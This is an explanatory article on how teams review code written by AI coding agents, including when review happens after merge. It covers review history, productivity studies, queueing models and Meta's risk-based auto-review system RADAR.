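# Human oversight of AI-written code when review happens after merge

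## How a code change is reviewed, merged and released

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. This is the norm at software companies and in large open-source projects. For about fifty years, the author and the reviewer were both people. Now a coding agent can take a written request and return a finished change. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, and some teams have responded by letting changes into the shared code before a person has looked at them. The easiest way to see what those teams give up and what they keep is to follow one small change from the request to the users.

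### From request to pull request

Suppose an online shop's checkout program requests delivery prices from a courier's server without a timeout, which Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* defines as the maximum time that a program waits for a request to complete. If the courier's server stops answering, the checkout keeps waiting, and every waiting request ties up memory and connections until the shop's own server runs out of them. Programmers often omit the timeout, though adding one can take a single line of code. Requests, a very popular Python package for making such calls, sets none by default. *How to Patch Requests to Have a Default Timeout* (2022) describes the result at one company, ev.energy, where background tasks took 45 minutes instead of 4.5 seconds while remote servers were down.

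A developer describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's task list. On GitHub, a site for hosting shared code, the developer can assign the issue to an agent called Copilot. According to *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, an independent guide, the agent copies the project, reads the code, plans the change and edits the files on a branch. A branch is a separate line of work that leaves the shared version untouched.

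The plan is the first of four points at which a person can review the change. No code exists yet, so a mistake can be corrected by editing a sentence of the plan. A reviewer can ask whether the checkout should show a standard price, show an error, or try again when the time runs out. Retrying a price lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment could charge the customer twice, because a timeout does not prove that the first request had no effect.

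When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that its author submits for checking before anyone accepts it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes one page that holds the description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what would change. (At Meta, "diff" means the whole pull request.)

### Checks, approval and merge

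Automated checks are programs that accept or reject a change by fixed rules. They include tests, security scans, type checks (which catch errors such as text where the program needs a number) and linters, which flag suspicious or untidy code. A test for the new timeout might start a fake courier server that never responds and confirm that the checkout stops waiting after two seconds, but it cannot show that two seconds is the right limit. By default, GitHub does not run checks that use its Actions service on Copilot's pull requests until a person clicks a button, because those checks can have access to passwords and other secrets. Teams can turn this requirement off.

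The pull request is the second point at which a person can check the change, but the diff does not contain enough information to judge the timeout. It shows one new number, and the reviewer also needs to know how quickly the courier's server normally answers. Amazon's engineers set a timeout by choosing how many false timeouts they will tolerate, say 0.1 percent of calls, and then looking up the time within which the other 99.9 percent complete. If that time is 1.4 seconds, a two-second limit is comfortable, but if it is three seconds, the new limit will break checkouts that used to work. When a limit is too low and the program retries every call that exceeds it, the extra traffic can also slow the other server further, until all requests are failing and retrying.

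Many projects then require a set number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer who gave Copilot the task cannot supply one of them, so another reviewer must. An agent reviewer is an AI system that reads a pull request and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature that lets an agent reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A project's records may therefore show that every change had the required approvals without showing that a person read it.

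After approval comes the merge, which accepts the change into the shared codebase. Meta calls this landing.

### Merged code may not have reached anyone

Merging changes the files that developers share, but the new code reaches servers and customers' phones only after the team builds the program and releases it. Some teams release automatically within minutes of each merge. Others collect merged changes for a week or a month, or merge new code behind a switch that keeps it inactive until they are ready. A team can therefore still catch a merged defect before it harms anyone, if it finds the defect before release. When release is automatic, there may be too little time for a person to read the change.

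The third point at which a person can review code is after it is merged but before it is released. In post-merge review, people read code that the team has already merged, which may mean every change, a sample or a whole area of the program. Deferred review means merging a particular change on condition that a person reads it later. Reading a whole area can expose problems that no single diff contains. Amazon gives the example of a customer's request that passes through five services before it reaches a database. If each service tries a failing call three times, the attempts multiply at each layer, and a database that was already struggling receives 243 times its normal load. Each retry rule is a sensible change of a few lines, so a reviewer who saw them in five pull requests, weeks apart, could reasonably approve all five.

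The fourth point is the running product, the only place some faults show up. An Amazon engineer describes a system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after a new version went out, when a few requests failed. The timer included the time needed to set up a secure connection, which a newly started server had to do only once. Careful reading might have found this, but the pattern of failures led the team to it. They first raised the limit and later had each server open its connections before it took any traffic.

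AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends watching error rates and response times after release, with alarms for errors that persist. If either measure gets worse, the team can revert the change by merging another that undoes it. A failure serious enough for the team to record formally is called an incident. Many teams also limit the possible harm with a staged release, in which a small share of users or machines gets the change first.

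### From inspection meetings to pull requests

In the 1940s and 1950s, programmers did little more to review code than ask colleagues for help when they were stuck. Formal review dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the procedure he had developed at IBM. A moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester went through an overview, private preparation, an inspection meeting, the repair of errors and a follow-up. Fagan wrote that the meeting was "intended just to find errors". One participant talked the others through every branch of the logic, and the moderator noted each error and kept the group from searching for solutions.

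Fagan's code inspections were slow. He allowed about 150 lines of code an hour, in sessions of at most two hours and no more than two sessions a day, so four people could inspect some 600 lines in a day. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 82 percent of all the errors discovered during inspection, testing and the first six months of use. That result comes from a single program by two programmers, and Fagan cautioned that his IBM results did not represent every situation either. He also had teams inspect the design before anyone wrote code, because correcting an error early cost a tenth to a hundredth of what it cost in the last half of the process. The same reasoning supports reading an agent's plan before it writes code.

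Later researchers doubted that the meeting was worthwhile. According to Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Lawrence Votta found in the 1990s that reviewers spot most defects while preparing alone. Fagan had reported the opposite. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache could not have gathered their contributors in a room, so they reviewed text files of proposed changes by email. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) mention in *Modern Code Review* that trusted contributors to such projects could sometimes add their code first and have it reviewed afterwards. Review after merge is therefore much older than coding agents. Web-based tools came next, including Google's Mondrian (2006) and GitHub (2008), which made the pull request popular.

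Modern code review is far lighter than an inspection. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours. The purpose of review had also changed. The early employee who introduced it at Google told them that the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary.

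### What reviewers expect and what they deliver

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classifying 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the most common top reason for reviewing, named by 44 percent of the programmers, but only 14 percent of the comments were about defects. Another 29 percent suggested improvements to working code, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logical errors, mostly simple ones such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five were about security.

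These counts don't reflect how much each comment matters, and a single comment that prevents an outage is worth more than fifty about naming. They also leave out mistakes that authors corrected because a colleague was going to read the code, and the sample comes from one company. Still, the interviews were consistent with the counts, as several developers complained that reviewers looked for easy errors and overlooked real ones.

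Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough. Questions and answers about what a change meant formed the second largest group of comments. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding, well above suggesting improvements. Nine in ten said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. Similarly, the reviewer of the two-second timeout can comment on the variable's name without knowing the courier's server, but needs that knowledge to judge whether two seconds is the right value.

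Review also spreads knowledge of the code among developers. Nearly all the Microsoft interviewees mentioned this unprompted, though learning leaves little trace in the record and only 12 of the 570 comments were clearly about it. The Google data support this indirectly. Developers there see many more files by reviewing and editing than by editing alone, and those in their first year typically receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. This is consistent with review teaching people, although reviewers may also simply trust veterans more. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, all of them called review at Google valuable, though only 2 said the comments had found a bug.

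People disagree about whether an agent can supply this second benefit. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) applied Bacchelli and Bird's categories to 278,790 GitHub review conversations from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments were about improvements or defects. People also asked questions to help them understand, in 31 percent of their comments on human-written code and 17 percent of those on agent-written code. The reason for the difference is unclear, but perhaps reviewers expect less useful answers when they ask an agent to explain its intent.

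Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that none of this requires a human reader. He says agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply, including spreading knowledge, because they can write explanations and update the documentation at each merge. He also says human review takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours, citing the Google study, but the logs in that study show an average of 3.2 hours a week, or about 8 percent of a forty-hour week. Engineering Enablement, a newsletter on developer productivity, argued the opposite in 2026. It said that automated review may well settle whether a change is sound, but no colleague learns anything from it, and the effects appear months later, in an outage or a redesign, when nobody remembers why the code is as it is. An agent's explanation helps only if someone reads it. Monperrus grants that informal conversation between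 colleagues could suffer, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. In the newsletter's view, automation can handle the routine work. Both sides therefore accept that people will read only some of the changes, but they disagree over how to choose them. The open questions are which changes a person should read, at which of the four points, and what should cover the rest.

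## Why reviewers cannot keep up with coding agents

Coding agents let a company write more code, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied the effects in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code and reviews on GitHub, tasks in the task-management program Jira, calendars, and each firm's use of AI coding tools.

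The two Harvard economists have revised the paper as new data came in. The latest version, dated 14 November, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay for software developers. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 44 percent more lines of code and opened 35.7 percent more pull requests. Approval of those pull requests took 56.1 percent longer, and the number of finished tasks rose by only 13.7 percent, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. Finished tasks are the better measure of what a firm gains because, as the German podcast episode *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026) notes about the study, what matters is whether more useful features reach customers.

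### How the study separates the effect of agents

Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted agents at different times. In an invented example, approval at one firm took 20 hours before it adopted agents and 32 hours afterwards. Over the same months, approval time at a similar firm without agents rose from 20 hours to 22. The first firm's approval time rose by 12 hours, but it would probably have risen by 2 hours without agents, so the estimated effect is 10 hours. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and "staggered" means that the adoption dates vary.

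The method assumes that without agents, early adopters would have followed the same path as firms that adopted later or never. Chen and Stratton argue that the adoption date depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also buy agents just as it starts an ambitious new product, which would make its changes harder to review with or without agents. The estimates also average over everyone at the firm, including people who never used the agents, so the effect on heavy users is probably larger.

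An earlier version, from August, gave lower figures. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the technology site Ars Technica on that version's review results. Those results appear here beside the newer ones.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Recorded work events | 300 million | 445 million |
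| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

The estimate for finished tasks changed most between the August and November versions. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent, and the November estimate is just above that limit. The five extra months of data probably matter, since firms had newer agents and more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed, and it is unclear from the totals how much each contributed. In both versions, finished work grew far less than the number of pull requests. In the August version, Chen and Stratton also trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, to check whether tasks had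 become bigger. The predicted time did not change.

So far, firms have responded mainly by moving engineers' time from coding to review. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. In August they found no significant change in employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total staff.

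### Gains shrink between writing and release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with an equally active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Similarly, new apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps during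 the apps' first three months did not rise in any of them.

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage of production as a mixture of two inputs, the output of the previous stage and human effort. They then estimate how easily one can replace the other. The result is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. (At zero, the inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.) For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means:

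output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Even infinite code would raise it by only 26 percent. Weighting code and effort equally is a simplification, but other weights also produce a ceiling, which output can exceed only if human effort increases or less of it is needed.

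Human review may not explain all of this. A project that publishes once a month can double the changes in each release without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues also infer the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains. Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use. Chen and Stratton's records are more direct evidence because they show how long the reviews took.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person at Meta contained 105.9 percent more lines than a year earlier. Each developer also produced 51 percent more changes a month, and agents accounted for over 80 percent of that increase. If both rises applied to the same changes, each developer would be sending colleagues about three times as many lines to read. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24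 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The paper uses these figures to justify a system that reviews and lands some low-risk changes automatically, so Adams and colleagues had an interest in showing that the problem was serious. However, the two independent studies found a trend in the same direction.

### A review queue with five reviewers

A team that has coped comfortably for years can fall behind after a fairly small increase in pull requests. Suppose that five reviewers can together handle 60 a week. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of review, in weeks, is:

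1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 45 pull requests a week, each takes an average of 1/15 of a week to get through review, or 2 hours 40 minutes of a 40-hour working week. With 57, the average is 1/3 of a week, or more than 13 working hours, so a 27 percent increase in pull requests makes the process five times as long. With 61, there is no stable average, because the backlog keeps growing by about one pull request a week. The average increase in Chen and Stratton's November version, 35.7 percent, would take this team from 45 pull requests a week to 61.

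Waiting time grows so quickly because reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet week to review pull requests that arrive in a busy one. When ten extra pull requests arrive at once, a team that can review 15 more a week than it normally receives clears them in a few days. If the team can review only three more, it needs more than three weeks, and another burst has usually arrived by then.

This model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, makes strong assumptions. It assumes that pull requests arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly around a fixed average, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that reviewers do not speed up when the queue is long. Finally, it treats the five reviewers as a single very fast one. Five separate reviewers who each handle 12 pull requests a week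 would need an average of about 4.6 hours at 45 arrivals a week and 15 hours at 57, so the time still rises steeply as arrivals increase.

Agents may violate the assumption that pull requests arrive independently. A developer can start ten agents before lunch and submit ten pull requests in the afternoon, and this bunching makes waits for review longer.

Reviewers are not interchangeable either. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. Suppose only one of the five reviewers understands the shop's payment code, and she can review 12 changes a week. If 11 of the team's pull requests each week concern payments, the formula gives an average of a week for each of them, even if her four colleagues have time to spare. This is also why Woodruff doubts that companies can solve the problem by hiring. A new employee can review little of the payment code until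 he understands it, and the person who teaches him may well be the same overloaded colleague.

### Each change takes more work to review

Companies can move people from coding to reviewing, as the Jellyfish firms did. If the team of five spent 43.4 percent more time on review, and each change took as much effort as before, its capacity would rise from 60 to 86 changes a week. With 61 changes arriving a week, each would take an average of 1/25 of a week to get through review, less than before the team adopted agents. But at the Jellyfish firms, approval took over 50 percent longer. Either the added hours are not going to the people with the longest queues, or each change now takes more work.

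There is some evidence that each change takes more work. In the November version, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9 percent, and the review itself, once somebody had started, took 58.5 percent longer. The second figure does not necessarily mean 58.5 percent more reading, since a review that lasts two days may include a day of waiting for the author to answer. More rounds of review would lengthen it as well. Zhong and colleagues, in their study of GitHub conversations, found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code came from an AI system, according to Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

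Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Few respondents seemed to treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, the author gave a reason that fitted the project, and someone had tested it beyond the automated checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after merge. When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". The checkout's two-second timeout would carry such a debt if nobody had looked up the courier's usual response time before submitting it. The survey responses are self-reports, and actual behaviour may differ.

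### Who reviews agents' pull requests now

Most pull requests from agents on GitHub have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. The counts follow, with shares calculated from them.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a review |
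|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

A person left a recorded review on 5,350 of the pull requests, or 16 percent. People may have read many of the others. A maintainer can look through a short change and merge it without writing anything, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it. The counts also include both pull requests that projects merged and ones they rejected or ignored.

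Duma and colleagues looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, and found that a person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones. This negligible difference does not support the idea that people neglect agents' work in particular. Low rates of recorded human review seem to be normal for these projects, whoever wrote the code.

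The reviews did differ in kind. People reviewed 16.5 percent of the human pull requests without any agent taking part, but only 5.7 percent of the agents'. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on human work. Duma and colleagues put nearly all the other comments into one category, which includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). A person who left a review may therefore have read very little of the code, and someone else may have read it carefully without leaving one.

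### Do overloaded reviewers wave changes through?

Reviewers with too much to read might start approving changes they have barely looked at. Woodruff claimed in November that most teams do this, but withdrew the claim two days later after reading Chen and Stratton's new version.

Chen and Stratton found that the active part of review took longer, comments per pull request rose, and, in the August version, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes nearly doubled. Rubber-stamping should have the opposite effect, making reviews shorter and reducing objections. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Some open-source maintainers also seem to have become stricter. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than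 the estimated rate without the change.

The comments are weaker evidence than they seem, because agents write some of them. According to Slashdot, agents wrote 23.3 percent of review comments in the August data. Suppose a typical set of pull requests used to attract 100 comments, all by people, and now attracts 135. If agents wrote 23.3 percent of the 135, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. This estimate is rough because it combines an average effect of adoption with a share for the whole sample, and because agents may already have written some of the original 100. Still, people may be writing about as many comments per pull request as before, but on more pull requests. That would be evidence against rubber-stamping, but it would not show that people are reading each change more closely.

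The evidence from bug reports is uncertain too. A bug report in Jira can describe anything from a misaligned button to a lost payment, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on incidents. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for Jellyfish may be better organised than most. Averages over hundreds of firms can also hide some where nobody reads the code.

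*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider trend. The one large effect she linked to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent longer.

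Awan's comparison cannot rule out that AI made reviewers more lenient everywhere, because both of her groups would then have changed together, as she observed. Even a project with no visible agent activity may receive plenty of code that its contributors wrote with AI, which is why Demirer and colleagues took their comparison group from a year earlier. Her study does show that when agents arrived in a project, its reviewers did not become noticeably laxer than reviewers elsewhere. Together with the Jellyfish data, this makes it unlikely that rubber-stamping is the usual response at companies, but the question is still open for public projects.

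Woodruff now sees the bottleneck as a safeguard that is working under heavy load. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent and finished tasks by 13.7 percent, and he takes the gap to be bad code that reviewers caught and sent back. This probably explains part of the gap. Waiting alone cannot explain it, because a team that clears 57 pull requests a week merges 57 a week however long each one has waited. But developers may also be splitting the same task into more pull requests or using agents to tidy code without logging the work in Jira, and in some firms the backlog may still be growing. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these contributes.

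Companies have a strong reason to speed up review. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and found that if review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Five-year forecasts depend heavily on the model, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a manager who sees them will want faster approvals. Woodruff worries that a team can speed up approvals either by making changes smaller and easier to understand or by approving more of them without anyone reading them. A manager who watches only the time to approval cannot tell which the team has chosen.

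## Sorting changes by risk

When people can read only some changes, they do not always read the ones that matter most. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests that change both a program and the infrastructure it runs on, where one mistake can take down a whole service. The level of review was steady for human pull requests of this kind but not for agents'. Among contributors without special privileges in a project, 82.7 percent of human pull requests got an outside review, compared with 63.6 percent of agents'. The gap remained after adjusting for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity.

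Some companies now estimate the risk of each change to decide whether a person must read it before merge. Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), has handled as many as 25,000 changes in a day. Adams and colleagues described it in May.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta's engineers approve the codemod once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. If a language model writes the edits, the results can vary, so each change has to pass the later steps.

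RACER is an agent that finds and does maintenance work, such as deleting unused code, by following prepared prompts called runbooks. Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, counted more than 500 runbooks and described a "wall of diffs" that can overload reviewers. A runbook can merge changes without a human reviewer only if, over the previous 60 days, it had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged changes to judge it by. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a history of reverts. Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with established records. A runbook that has worked for months can still go wrong, and the cap limits how many bad changes it can merge before someone notices.

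A person who writes a change must have a suitable role or enough recent changes, and must belong to a rotation of engineers who respond to failures. RADAR then sets aside changes that need human review regardless of risk, including changes to open-source code and to code that falls under financial-reporting law. It also sets aside drafts by people and changes that a reviewer has already rejected.

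Most of the remaining changes get a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm. RADAR's thresholds are percentiles, so at P5 only the lowest-scoring 5 percent of changes go forward. The usual threshold is P5 for changes by people, P20 for most AI sources and P50 for runbooks with strong safety records. Each organisation within Meta can set its own, and Adams and colleagues mention one that effectively skips the score for automated sources and relies on the next step.

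In that step an agent reviewer reads the code and must place every part of the change, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, in a category that Meta considers safe, such as formatting, documentation or the removal of unused code. A single sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, disqualifies the change. Fixed rules then provide a final validation, and a change that fails at any stage goes to a person.

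If a change from an AI source passes every check, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. An author whose own change passes may merge it immediately, provided it is reviewed later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria and waives the later review if the change meets them. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

The checkout's two-second timeout shows how a faulty change might get through. Meta's safe categories include defensive programming, meaning code that guards against failures, and a timeout fits that description. An agent reviewer could classify the change correctly and approve it with high confidence if it had no data showing that the courier's server often needs three seconds. The risk score might still stop the change, since P5 admits only one in twenty.

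### Learning risk from past incidents

Meta first used its Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it held back changes because a failure would be costly and few engineers were at work to fix it. The score let Meta hold back only the riskiest changes. Meta (2025) credits the score with ending its major code freezes.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested versions of the score on past changes. The version then in use was a regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts such as the number of files in the change, the author's experience with them and their history of incidents. It did not take the code itself as input, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a file with a history of incidents. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained a language model on past changes, labelled by whether they had caused a severe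 incident. The model predicts 1 for a risky change and 0 for a safe one, and the score is the probability it assigns to 1.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Adams and colleagues now give 60 percent as an example of the share of incidents that the score can catch in the riskiest 10 percent of changes. Most of the flagged changes are still false alarms, because incidents are rare. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, estimate that about two changes in a thousand at Meta cause an outage, or 200 in 100,000. If the riskiest 10,000 include 120 of those, the other 9,880 flagged changes, or nearly 99 percent, are harmless. The remaining 80 are among the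 90,000 changes with lower scores. A change with a low score is unlikely to cause an outage, but at this scale a company will still have dozens of outages from changes that its model rated fairly safe.

### Does RADAR's record show that human review is unnecessary?

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

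They also report that the median time from submission to close was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes. This is impossible, because a 100 percent reduction would already bring the time to zero. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, or 43 hours for every 10 under RADAR, which is a 77 percent reduction. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70 percent.

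The low incident rate is harder to interpret, since RADAR picks changes that are safer to begin with. If the riskiest 10 percent of changes hold 60 percent of the incidents, the ratio between their incident rate and that of the rest is:

(60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5

This ratio would exist even if every change got the same review. If a company stopped reviewing the safer 90 percent of changes, they could still have far fewer incidents per change than the ones people review. That difference would not show that review is useless or that it causes incidents.

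RADAR's P50 threshold splits changes into a safer half and a riskier half. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the safer half held 15.4 percent of incidents under the regression and about 11 percent under the language model, so its incident rate was 5.5 to 8 times lower than the riskier half's. RADAR reports a factor of 50. The stricter P5 threshold for people's changes, the exclusions and the AI review, which favours work that seldom takes down a service, such as deleting unused code, probably explain some of the difference. The published figures do not show how much each contributes, or whether the lack of human review slightly raised the incident rate.

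RADAR's reported revert and incident rates may also be too low for a fair comparison, because they are per change reviewed and RADAR did not merge about 204,000 of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did merge, its rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high as reported. If the rates for other changes count only merged ones, RADAR would then have about half the revert rate of other changes and one thirty-first of their incident rate.

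Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not causal, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and altered the rules during the rollout. They add that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, revert a harmless change as a precaution, or blame the wrong change when several merge close together. They still conclude that Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50 without harming safety. But they report reverts and incidents only for the whole period, so a rise after the threshold was relaxed could easily go unnoticed in the totals.

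According to a footnote, domain experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is odd, but presumably the experts judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence about human review, but the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the experts' method. If other changes cause incidents at Liu and colleagues' rate of two in a thousand, a fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents. Even if reviewers could catch one such incident in ten, there would be an 11 percent chance that they could catch none of the 21.

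Meta could settle the question by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, compares changes that are more alike than Meta's, because all of them carried the same low-risk label. Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time, so there are too few reverts to tell whether review had an effect. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they felt least sure about.

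### Which change to read first

A risk score estimates how dangerous a change is, but the best order for reading also depends on what a reader can do about the danger. A general rule is to read first the change with the highest value of:

(chance of a fault × harm × chance that a reader catches it) ÷ reading time

The result is the harm that a reader can expect to prevent per minute. Suppose that the online shop has one reviewer and three changes waiting, with these invented figures:

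| | Retry failed payments | Add courier timeout | Upgrade the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Harm | $100,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance that a reader catches it | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Reading time | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected harm if nobody reads it | $5,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm prevented per minute | $150 | $100 | $17 |

The reviewer should read the payment change first and the timeout change second. The database upgrade has the highest expected harm and the timeout change the lowest, but faults in such an upgrade often appear only under real traffic, so an hour of reading would prevent little of that harm. The shop would do better to spend the hour preparing a staged release.

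The order also depends on the reviewer. One who doesn't know how fast the courier's server responds might catch a bad timeout only 5 percent of the time. That lowers the value of reading the timeout change from $100 a minute to $10, below that of the database upgrade.

The rule also sets a stopping point. If the reviewer's time costs the shop $2 a minute and reviewing a change is worth only 50 cents a minute, the change isn't worth reading to find faults, though someone might still read it to learn the code.

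Defect-prediction researchers have long used a simpler version. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) describes how Mende and Koschke ranked code by estimated risk per line, and cites another method that found 35 percent of defects with 20 percent of the effort. These rankings do not account for how much harm a defect would do or whether a reader would notice it. Meta's score partly accounts for harm, because it predicts incidents and ignores lesser faults, but it does not estimate whether reading the code would help.

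### More attention for the riskiest changes

Meta has run randomised experiments at the other end of the scale, on the changes it scores as riskiest. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 percent into two groups over five weeks. One group went through the normal process. In the other, a program assigned an extra reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

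In the second group, authors abandoned 13 percent more changes and reviewers wrote 6 percent more comments. The number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6 percent. Despite this extra attention, the time from submission to merge rose by only 0.45 percent.

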